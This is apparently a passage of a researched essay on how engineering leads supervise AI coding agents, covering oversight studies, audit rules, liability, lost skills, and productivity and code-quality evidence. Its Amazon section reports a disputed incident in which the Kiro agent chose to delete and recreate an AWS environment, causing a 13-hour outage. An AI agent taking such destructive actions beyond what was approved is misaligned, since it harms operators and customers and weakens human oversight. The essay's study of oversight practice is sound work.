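Park and colleagues studied how experienced developers divide up supervision. They watched 19 developers work with agents for about 40 minutes on tasks from their own projects, and had each one draw a diagram of the process. They then examined 102 Reddit discussions, with 12,912 comments, from May to August 2026.

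The researchers started from Thomas Sheridan's framework for people who oversee autopilots and industrial robots. Sheridan treated checking the result as part of monitoring the machine. The 19 developers saw it as a separate stage, because they often left an agent to work alone and judged only the result. In the first 30 Reddit discussions that the researchers coded, review accounted for 366 of the 1,114 excerpts about supervision, more than any other stage. Developers also handed this stage over to agents most extensively.

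| Who supervises | Typical work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Noticing stuck agents, reviewing code, sending faults back | A second agent checks the code and returns it until it has no complaints |
| Agents and people together | Agents make routine checks and people judge what is left | A program passes messages between two agents, but freezes and alerts the developer if anything odd happens |
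| People | Small edits, corrections that keep failing, code they want to understand | A developer fixes a line by hand because explaining it would take longer |

Developers who shared reviewing with agents said that people and agents catch different kinds of errors. One preferred to look at a change only after agents had dealt with the obvious mistakes and any departures from the specification. That order is sensible because human reviewers are the most expensive, and it saves their time for errors the agents couldn't find.

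The work in the last row is there mostly because it was quicker to do by hand or because the developer wanted to keep understanding the code. Neither reason has much to do with risk. A developer who followed these habits could end up making trivial edits by hand while an agent reviews the payment code. Fung's list is a better guide to what a lead should keep.

The study describes how people supervise agents but doesn't show which practices work. Park and colleagues looked for discussions with many comments about supervision, so their sample probably over-represents people with elaborate arrangements. They leave open whether handing review to agents improves the code.

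### Amazon's missing second approval

Amazon's experience shows what can happen when an agent acts without a second reviewer, although Amazon disputes much of the story. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that AWS engineers let Kiro, the company's own coding agent, make changes to an AWS system in mid-December 2025. According to GeekWire's summary of that report, the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. The Decoder, citing the same report, adds that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers who operated them, and that those engineers didn't need the usual approval from a second person.

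Amazon replied in February 2026 that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or with a manual change. It said the fault affected one service, used by customers to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted the company about it. An AWS spokesperson called the event brief, according to The Standard. The Financial Times had reported a second AWS outage involving AI. Amazon called that claim entirely false, and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event happened elsewhere in Amazon.

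The two accounts of December can both be true, because an agent can choose a destructive action that a person has given it permission to take. Amazon did not deny in its reply that Kiro had made the changes. One of its remedies was mandatory peer review for access to production. The Stack points out that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access. Those details matter because a colleague who approves an engineer's access for the afternoon hasn't approved whatever the engineer's agent then does with it.

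The more famous dispute concerns Amazon's shopping website. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the site had four high-severity incidents in one week in March 2026, one of which kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices for six hours. An internal document had named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but someone removed the reference before the meeting to discuss them. According to an internal email reported by the Financial Times, the remedy was to require a more senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*).

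Amazon denies reports that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

Other leaked documents do describe extra checks. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible, announced temporary measures to add "controlled friction" to changes in about 335 critical systems. The leaked measures and Amazon's denial could both be accurate if Amazon tightened the rules for those systems whether or not an engineer had used AI. Either way, the sign-off rule is disputed, so leads can't reliably cite it as Amazon's established practice.

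The rule would have been hard to follow in any case. Suppose a senior engineer signs for six colleagues who each produce ten AI-assisted changes a week. At 42 minutes a review, reviewing them would take 42 hours a week. Unless the rule covered only a few systems, the senior engineer would soon approve changes without reading them.

For the mistake that Amazon describes, though, a colleague who had worked on the system for years might have been the right reviewer, because they might have known that the wiki was out of date. A reviewing agent could have consulted the same wiki and agreed with the bad advice. Using a different company's model does not prevent mistakes that come from a shared source.

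A year after the December incident, the team that builds Kiro relies on agents even more. In *One engineer, 50 agents* (Doerrfeld, 2026), Kathy Kam, who leads the team's engineering, says that one engineer may have as many as 50 agents running, some of which review and fix the others' work. Her team scrutinises decisions according to how hard they would be to undo. It wants as many optional extensions to Kiro as possible because they are loosely connected to the core and easy to remove. It takes longer to decide how Kiro should store memories of earlier work because users will come to rely on the result. Allocating review this way makes better use of senior engineers than allocating it by who typed the code or whether AI helped, though Kam is describing a product that her company sells.

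### What the signer vouches for

Companies that sell software to other companies often have to satisfy a security auditor. Two common standards are SOC 2, an American framework for reporting on a company's controls, and ISO 27001, an international standard for information security. Randall read both to find out whether they require a person to have written or read the code. He concludes that, for software changes, they cover the process and who approved the result, and that auditors don't check who wrote the code.

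Separation of duties, which Barings neglected, is an important part of that process. Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* reports that the 2022 revision of the SOC 2 guidance calls for it so that nobody can approve or test their own work. Randall notes that this guidance isn't strictly mandatory, but auditors build their tests around it. They sample changes and look for the request, the approval and the test results, as well as access settings that stop people from releasing their own changes. They expect one named person on the change and a different one on the approval, so a change that an agent submits under a shared account, with nobody answerable for it, would fail.

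GitHub has built this separation into its own coding agent. The agent can't approve or merge its own pull requests, and the developer who assigned the task can't approve them either. But other agents often run with their user's login and can do whatever that user can. As of August 2026, a team also couldn't let an agent add code to a GitHub project without giving it permission to merge. The team has to set separate rules that block merging until another person approves.

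None of this ensures that the person who approves a change has read it. One Amazon engineer told Nolan that people rely on AI so much that "they stop reviewing the code altogether". Randall imagines a reviewer who receives 200 pull requests from agents each week. With two focused hours of review each working day, that reviewer could spend three minutes on each pull request, enough to read about 20 lines carefully. An auditor who sampled 25 of those changes would still find a proper approval on record for each.

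Better agents can make the problem worse. If one change in 20 is defective, this reviewer faces ten defects a week and has reason to stay alert. If one in 500 is defective, the reviewer faces one about every two and a half weeks, and after hundreds of sound changes is more likely to expect the next to be sound too. Randall also expects the job of signing to gradually fall to whoever is least able to refuse it, because the signer is blamed for a bad change and gets no credit for a good one.

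He suggests asking reviewers more specific questions, such as whether the new test reproduces the bug a customer reported. People are better at answering such questions than at finding a rare mistake in a long list of changes. For the riskiest changes, he would have two people review together and challenge each other with agreed questions. He offers these only as ways to reduce the problem, since people who supervise automated machinery have struggled with it for decades.

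Another option is to approve a kind of change once, in advance. Many teams already let a program called Dependabot update the outside libraries that their software uses, and merge the update automatically if the tests pass. Nobody signs each update, but someone used a settings file with a named owner to allow these merges, and that person answers for the decision. Randall suspects that people rarely read these updates even when they had to click "approve", and that automating the approval therefore lost little. He advises finding the approvals that have become a formality, then either automating them openly or starting to read the changes again.

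A lead can be equally honest about how a single change was checked. For the delivery form, the lead's approval could record that a person had read the 150 lines involving payment fraud and customer addresses, had tried the form in staging, and had relied on a reviewing agent for the rest. An auditor, or a colleague investigating a fault six months later, would learn much more from that than from a name. That record wouldn't be enough for aircraft, medical devices or cars, where standards call for a trail from each requirement to the code and its tests, with a responsible engineer at each step. Teams in those industries would have to produce that trail as they work.

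### Who pays when nobody has read the code

*Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* finds three legal gaps around StrongDM's software factory, where people neither write nor review the code. If an access control system fails because of code that no person saw, it isn't clear whether the engineers who designed the factory, the AI company or the seller should be liable. If a customer asks how the software was made, the seller can truthfully say that agents built it and that it scored well on satisfaction, but there is no accepted standard for what score is good enough. And the contracts still contain "as is" disclaimers drafted when people wrote and checked the software.

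Stanford Law School's article suggests that a confident seller could offer a warranty based on how many scenarios the software had passed or how closely the test replicas matched the originals. According to the article, there were no known examples of such a warranty. Insurers have no category for such software, and investors would see the warranty as an unnecessary risk.

The article goes too far when it suggests that the law depends on somebody having looked at the work. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product and covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. The manufacturer can't escape liability by showing that an engineer signed every change or that none did, and it can't exclude this liability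 by contract.

The directive gives companies a reason to keep good records. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and if the manufacturer fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective. Test results and logs of what the reviewing agents examined could therefore matter more than a list of approvals. US law is less settled, and courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. Where a claim depends on negligence, the company has to defend the care it took, and an approval given in three minutes would be poor evidence of that.

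Much of the harm in this field falls outside the European rules, which protect individuals against death, injury, property damage and the loss of data they don't use professionally. A company that lost business because StrongDM's product locked out its staff would normally have to rely on its contract, subject to its disclaimers.

But if the online shop sold a phone app that erased a customer's family photographs, the customer could have a claim against the shop under the new rules. The shop would probably have to pay that cost itself. According to Randall, several large AI providers promise to defend customers against claims that generated code infringes copyright, but none will cover the cost of code that is simply wrong.

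## What is lost when nobody reads the code?

Suppose the shop's delivery form breaks on a Saturday and an agent tries twice to fix it and fails. A lead who only tried the form in staging has to work out, while customers wait, where the shop stores addresses and which other code uses them, whereas one who wrote the code or read it closely would already know.

The second lead does not understand this system. A lead can also lose the skills needed to judge any system, such as tracing an error to its cause or recognising a dangerous database command. The code, too, may deteriorate as it accumulates tangled and duplicated parts that nobody has seen. Artisans gave little thought to losing their knowledge or skills, because writing and reading code maintained both.

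### The ironies of automation

Factories had this problem decades before software teams did. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examined plants where computers handled routine control and human operators stood by to take over. Designers often saw the operators as unreliable and wanted to remove them, yet left them every task that the designers couldn't work out how to automate. The operators therefore still had to do the hardest part of the job, but without the easier work that had kept them in practice.

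Bainbridge explains why this leaves operators badly prepared. People recall knowledge quickly only if they use it often, and they learn how a process works by controlling it and seeing the results. Operators also need to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Those who controlled plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, whereas someone called to an emergency has to act on very little information. And an operator usually has to take over because something unusual has gone wrong, which takes more skill than routine operation.

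Watching the automation is no substitute for practice. After about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where little happens, so an industrial plant needs automatic alarms, and then somebody has to notice when an alarm stops working. Managers sometimes made operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A reviewer who clicks "approve" 200 times a week can similarly approve code without noticing what it does.

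Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. A controller that keeps adjusting for a small leak may conceal the leak until it is too large to control. *How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (2026) finds a similar effect in a simulation of software teams, where agents that repair failures can mask them and so let more defects escape in strong teams. The simulation shows how this could happen, but it doesn't measure how often it happens in real teams.

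Bainbridge also worried that the next generation of operators would lack the experience of those watching automated plants in 1983, who had once run such plants by hand. Most engineering leads today are like those earlier operators, because they learned to judge code by writing it. More reliable agents could make the problem worse, because the people who supervise them will have fewer chances to practise. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

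The comparison with factories has limits. A lead can often restore the previous version of the software and take time to investigate, which a pilot can't do in the air. A lead can also ask an agent to explain the code. Experiments with programmers are therefore better evidence of what leads stand to lose than factories are.

### Understanding a program you asked for

*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people understand programs they have just built. 54 computer science students had up to 50 minutes to make a web page for a variant of noughts and crosses, played on a five-by-five board with two moves per turn. Half the students had an agent that edited their files. The others had a chatbot that gave only general help and short snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools used GPT-4.1.

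The agent group finished sooner and met more of the requirements. Everyone then answered questions about their own program, seeing only the snippets in the questions.

| Question about the student's own program | Agent group | Chatbot group |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
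| What would happen if this code changed? | 74% | 75% |

Guessing would score 50% on the second question, so students who had used the agent could barely recognise their own code. The groups' scores were almost equal on the last question. Balepur and colleagues suggest that this question was too easy, or that people who work with an agent still learn how their website behaves.

Next, the students had 20 minutes to add another way to win, coloured symbols and a reset button to their programs, with only the chatbot to help. The agent group's advantage largely disappeared, and the small difference that remained could have been chance. Balepur and colleagues estimate that two effects roughly cancelled out. Starting from better code went with scores about 18 percentage points higher, and understanding that code less well went with scores about 20 points lower. Those two figures are less reliable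 than the comparison between the groups, because the experiment assigned students to tools but not to levels of understanding.

Reading the agent's changes seemed to help. Students who accepted them one file at a time averaged 78% on the questions, compared with 62% for those who typed their next request and let the changes through. The students who went file by file had also done better on a test beforehand, which may explain part of the gap. Even they knew their programs less well than the average student in the chatbot group.

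With the agent, students who knew little about web programming submitted code as accurate as that of stronger students, but understood it less. So a lead can no longer tell from finished work who could repair it. Asking people how well they understand their code might help, because the students' ratings of their own understanding tended to match their scores.

These were students making one small game with an older model, and none of them had to keep it running for customers. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* found similar unfamiliarity with the code among professionals. In July and August 2025, its Microsoft researchers interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them Microsoft colleagues. One developer wanted to make a very small change, something like a font size, and spent "quite a bit of time" working out code an agent had written. Another compared reading an agent's code to reading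 somebody else's handwriting.

Some of the developers also felt they had to review everything again after each fix, because the agent might have changed other parts too. A 400-line change that needs three fixes would then take four readings, or 1,600 lines and about four hours of careful work. The developer could instead read only the lines that differ from the last version, but would have to remember the rest well enough to see what those lines affect.

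The developers took shortcuts to cope. They treated the agent's plan as a record of what it had done, relied on test results, skimmed, and trusted the agent on unfamiliar subjects. One developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had read every line, and it all "looked legit". A lead who requires people to read all the code could still end up with colleagues who can't judge what they read.

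### Learning to judge any code

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether people still learn from work they do with AI. They recruited 52 developers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once, and gave each of them up to 35 minutes to complete two small coding tasks with it. Half could use a GPT-4o chat assistant that could write complete solutions. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI.

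The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average (17%, according to Shen and Tamkin) and was not significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about debugging. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors and had to solve them alone. A lead also has to debug when an agent's repairs fail.

In the AI group, four people who left all the coding to the assistant averaged 39% on the quiz. Seven who asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors averaged 65%, and took two and a half minutes longer. Two who had it write the code and then asked it questions about the result averaged 86%. These groups are tiny and people chose how to use the assistant, so the differences may reflect the people as much as their approach.

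Shen and Tamkin's paper measured how much people learned about one new library in a single sitting. Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, notes that people are treating it as proof that AI makes you "slower and dumber", which is a broader claim. More than half of the participants had at least seven years of coding experience, although Anthropic, which supported the research, calls them "mostly junior" in its summary. They used a chat assistant, not an agent. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to be worse for learning because agents demand less of the user, but they didn't test that.

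Other experiments had conflicting results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes trials with 1,222 participants in which AI help improved people's immediate performance but harmed their later performance without it. The harm was concentrated among people who asked for solutions rather than hints. But in a supervised experiment with 211 people, access to an assistant raised scores on later tests taken without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 61st percentile. Most of the gain remained a week later. The gain went mainly to people who had asked for explanations, while those who had the assistant write for them lost their gains when they no longer had access to it.

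Across these experiments, people tended to learn more when they asked for explanations and less when they asked for finished work. This suggests that a lead who asks ten agents for finished work all day may learn less than one who spends ten minutes questioning an agent about a change before approving it. However, the experiments mostly studied people learning something new. They didn't follow experienced engineers for years to see whether unused skills fade, as Bainbridge described in plant operators.

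### How much more software do teams produce?

These losses might be worth accepting if agents deliver enough in return. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers, using public activity and Microsoft's data on who had adopted which tools. It matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier. The tools included GitHub Copilot, Claude and Codex, and ranged from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

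Developers who adopted all the kinds of tool made 180% more commits, worked on 50% more projects and published 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the human work between writing code and releasing it. Their model combines the supply of code, x, with human effort, h, and they estimate that neither can easily replace the other (an elasticity of substitution of 0.25). If both have equal weight, output is

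((x⁻³ + h⁻³) / 2)^(−1/3)

When x and h are both 1, output is 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21%, and multiplying it by ten raises output by 26%. Even unlimited code could hardly add more, because the amount of reviewing and testing hasn't changed. The equal weights are only an example, but the calculation shows why a team may gain more by easing the human work than by adding agents.

The number of new apps in Apple's and Google's stores also rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. Either many of the extra apps aren't very good or customers haven't found them yet, and the data can't show which. The study leaves out most software that companies build for themselves.

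In METR's early 2025 trial, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on their tasks when they used AI. People still cite that result, but it is out of date. METR later ran a follow-up with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, according to Dubach. Developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, though neither result ruled out a slowdown. Many developers also withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which probably hid some of the benefit. In February, METR (2026) judged that AI was likely speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier, but called its own data very weak evidence of how much.

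*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. Its developers used Cursor and later Claude Code, and Anthropic released its Opus 4.5 and 4.6 models during the study period. In June 2025, the chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44 pull requests a month, up from 21. After allowing for changes that affected everyone, the researchers attribute an increase of about 46% to AI at that month's level of use. Two other methods gave average effects of about 14% and 18%, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

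Reviewers at the company couldn't keep up. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a person commented on fell from 39% to 21%. Because the company was producing about three times as many pull requests, people still commented on more of them than before, but roughly four times as many went through without a comment from a human reviewer.

The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change stayed roughly flat, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But users are affected by the number of faults rather than the share. Each developer's reversals rose by about 40%, and bug fixes rose to 2.6 times their earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests overall. He and colleagues can't tell whether the extra fixes repaired new faults or old ones. They also caution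 that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is becoming harder to maintain.

### Does the code get worse?

The evidence on individual changes is fairly reassuring. *Not All Agents Are Equal* tracked 37,623 pull requests from five commercial agents and comparable human contributors for 90 days after they merged. No agent's code needed more maintenance per line than people's code. Projects reverted Codex's changes half as often as people's, and Devin's 1.3 times as often, so the choice of agent may matter more than the choice between an agent and a person.

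But if a team writes twice as many lines and each needs as much upkeep as before, the team has twice as much upkeep. Ninety days is also a short time for finding out whether a codebase has become hard to change. Studies of whole codebases are less reassuring. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026), by three of the researchers who studied the company, estimates how public projects changed after they adopted agents. One of its measures is cognitive complexity, a score for how hard code is to follow. Nesting conditions and loops inside one another raises the score.

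*A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026) makes similar estimates and also looks at the written instructions that projects keep for their agents.

| Projects that adopted agents | Rise in complexity | Rise in automatic warnings |
|---|---|---|
| An agent was the first AI tool | 35% | 18% |
| Developers already used AI in their code editor | 43% | 19% (could be chance) |
| Least structured instructions for agents | 53% | 24% |
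| More structured instructions | 27% | 14% |

The first two rows come from *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, which adjusts for the size of each codebase, so growth alone doesn't explain the rise. Commits also rose by 36% in projects where an agent was the first AI tool. They rose by only 3%, which could be chance, in projects where developers had already been using AI. These latter projects had more complicated code but no clear gain in output.

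The last two rows suggest that guidance helps. *A Few Pages of Markdown* found that output grew about as much with structured instructions as with unstructured ones, so structuring the instructions didn't seem to slow teams down. But teams that write good instructions are probably careful in other ways too, which may account for some of the benefit. Complexity didn't clearly rise in the projects with the most elaborate arrangements, but their share of duplicated lines grew by 31%. OpenAI's team had written rules but still needed regular clean-ups.

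Complexity is only a warning sign, and it might not matter if agents can work with code that people find hard to follow. He et al. cite a controlled experiment by Borg et al., which found no extra difficulty when other developers later changed code written with AI's help. But a person had worked on that code with the AI, so the result may not apply to code that nobody has read.

### Understanding what the system does

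Some engineers answer that a lead can leave the code to agents as long as the lead knows what the system is for, what it must never do and how it behaves. One developer in the Microsoft interviews would make people "100% responsible for test cases" and treat the source code as "a complete black box". When the requirements changed, people would update the tests and have AI rewrite all the code.

The best evidence for this comes from the last question in Balepur and colleagues' test. Students who had used the agent could hardly recognise their own code, yet they predicted the effect of a change as well as students who had not used it. But their program was a small game, and anyone can try every feature of a small game in a few minutes. The online shop has vouchers, refunds, foreign addresses and parcels already on their way, in more combinations than anyone will ever see.

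Colleagues may also ask questions that a lead can't answer just from seeing how the software behaves. Another developer in the same interviews reads and approves every line in serious projects, because people in meetings make decisions that depend on the developer knowing exactly how the code works. For example, a lead who knows only what the delivery form does can't tell the warehouse team whether it can safely rename a field in its database.

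Bainbridge's more basic objection was that when a computer makes decisions faster than a person can, and takes more into account, the person can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. But if the company automated those decisions because human judgement wasn't good enough, the person has no sound basis for rejecting them. This is less of a problem for refunds, where the lead knows what the customer is owed, than for the kind of code quality that maintainers judged in METR's study.

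A lead can test this higher-level understanding. Before asking an agent, the lead could write down what they expect to happen to new orders if the warehouse system is offline for an hour, then switch it off in staging. If the prediction is wrong, the lead knows what to study next.

### Relying on alarms and rollback

Others argue that nobody needs to understand the code if staged releases and automatic rollback let the team detect faults quickly and undo them. Bainbridge partly agreed, recommending automatic shutdown for processes that are simple and cheap to shut down. She wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost, where a failure would develop within seconds. She thought a plant shouldn't be built if no such response was possible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

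The shop can apply the same reasoning. It loses almost nothing by turning off a faulty gift-wrap page, so the lead doesn't need to understand that page. But it can't stop taking payments for a day while somebody learns how the payment code works.

At the company that He and colleagues studied, people examined less of the code and the share of reversals didn't rise, which gives this argument some support. But teams reverse a change only when they notice a fault. Rollback also doesn't fix the fault, which somebody has to repair before the new feature can return. If agents can nearly always make that repair, the lead's lack of understanding will seldom matter. So the argument depends on how often agents fail to make it, which the study did not measure.

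Alarms also won't catch code that gets a little more tangled each week unless the lead sets one for it. A program can record the complexity score and the share of duplicated lines every month and warn the lead when either has risen by a tenth, but somebody then has to know enough to decide what to do.

### Keeping some work by hand

Bainbridge's remedy was to let operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or to give them a simulator if that was impractical. At one automated plant she knew of, managers had to be present at night or the operators would switch to manual control. She thought operators wanted to know they could take over properly. Without that skill, they had a boring job with great responsibility.

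Both programming experiments provide some evidence that practice helps. The students who wrote their own code understood it better, and the developers who solved their own errors learned more about debugging. But neither experiment tested whether a lead who writes code for a few hours a week is better at judging agents' work, or how many hours would be enough.

Agents may draw some managers back to the code. In the company study, 42 managers increased their pull requests by about 86% after adopting AI, more than any other group. He and colleagues think AI is letting managers who had shipped little code contribute more. That brings them closer to the product, but it isn't the kind of practice Bainbridge had in mind, because a manager who accepts an agent's fix without asking what caused the fault learns almost nothing.

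If time for practice is short, engineers should probably spend it on debugging rather than on routine features or small edits. A lead could recreate an old fault in staging and have an engineer who wasn't involved find the cause without an agent. Two hours a fortnight would be 2.5% of the engineer's time, assuming a 40-hour week. Afterwards, the engineer could ask an agent to explain anything they had missed, much as the more successful learners in the experiments did. Engineers can't rehearse faults that nobody has foreseen, so Bainbridge advised teaching general problem-solving strategies rather than a fixed response to each fault.

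She also warned against making automation fail more often to keep people alert, because they would stop trusting it. Planting defects to test reviewers could have the same effect if the reviewers blame the agent for them. The lead can avoid this by telling reviewers in advance that some defects will be planted and by revealing each one after the review.

Practice matters most for engineers who have never worked without agents, because they have no earlier skill to draw on. Their finished work may look as good as anyone else's, just as the weaker students' work did. Before putting a new engineer in charge of the payment code at weekends, a lead could watch them trace a failed payment through that code, first alone and then with an agent.
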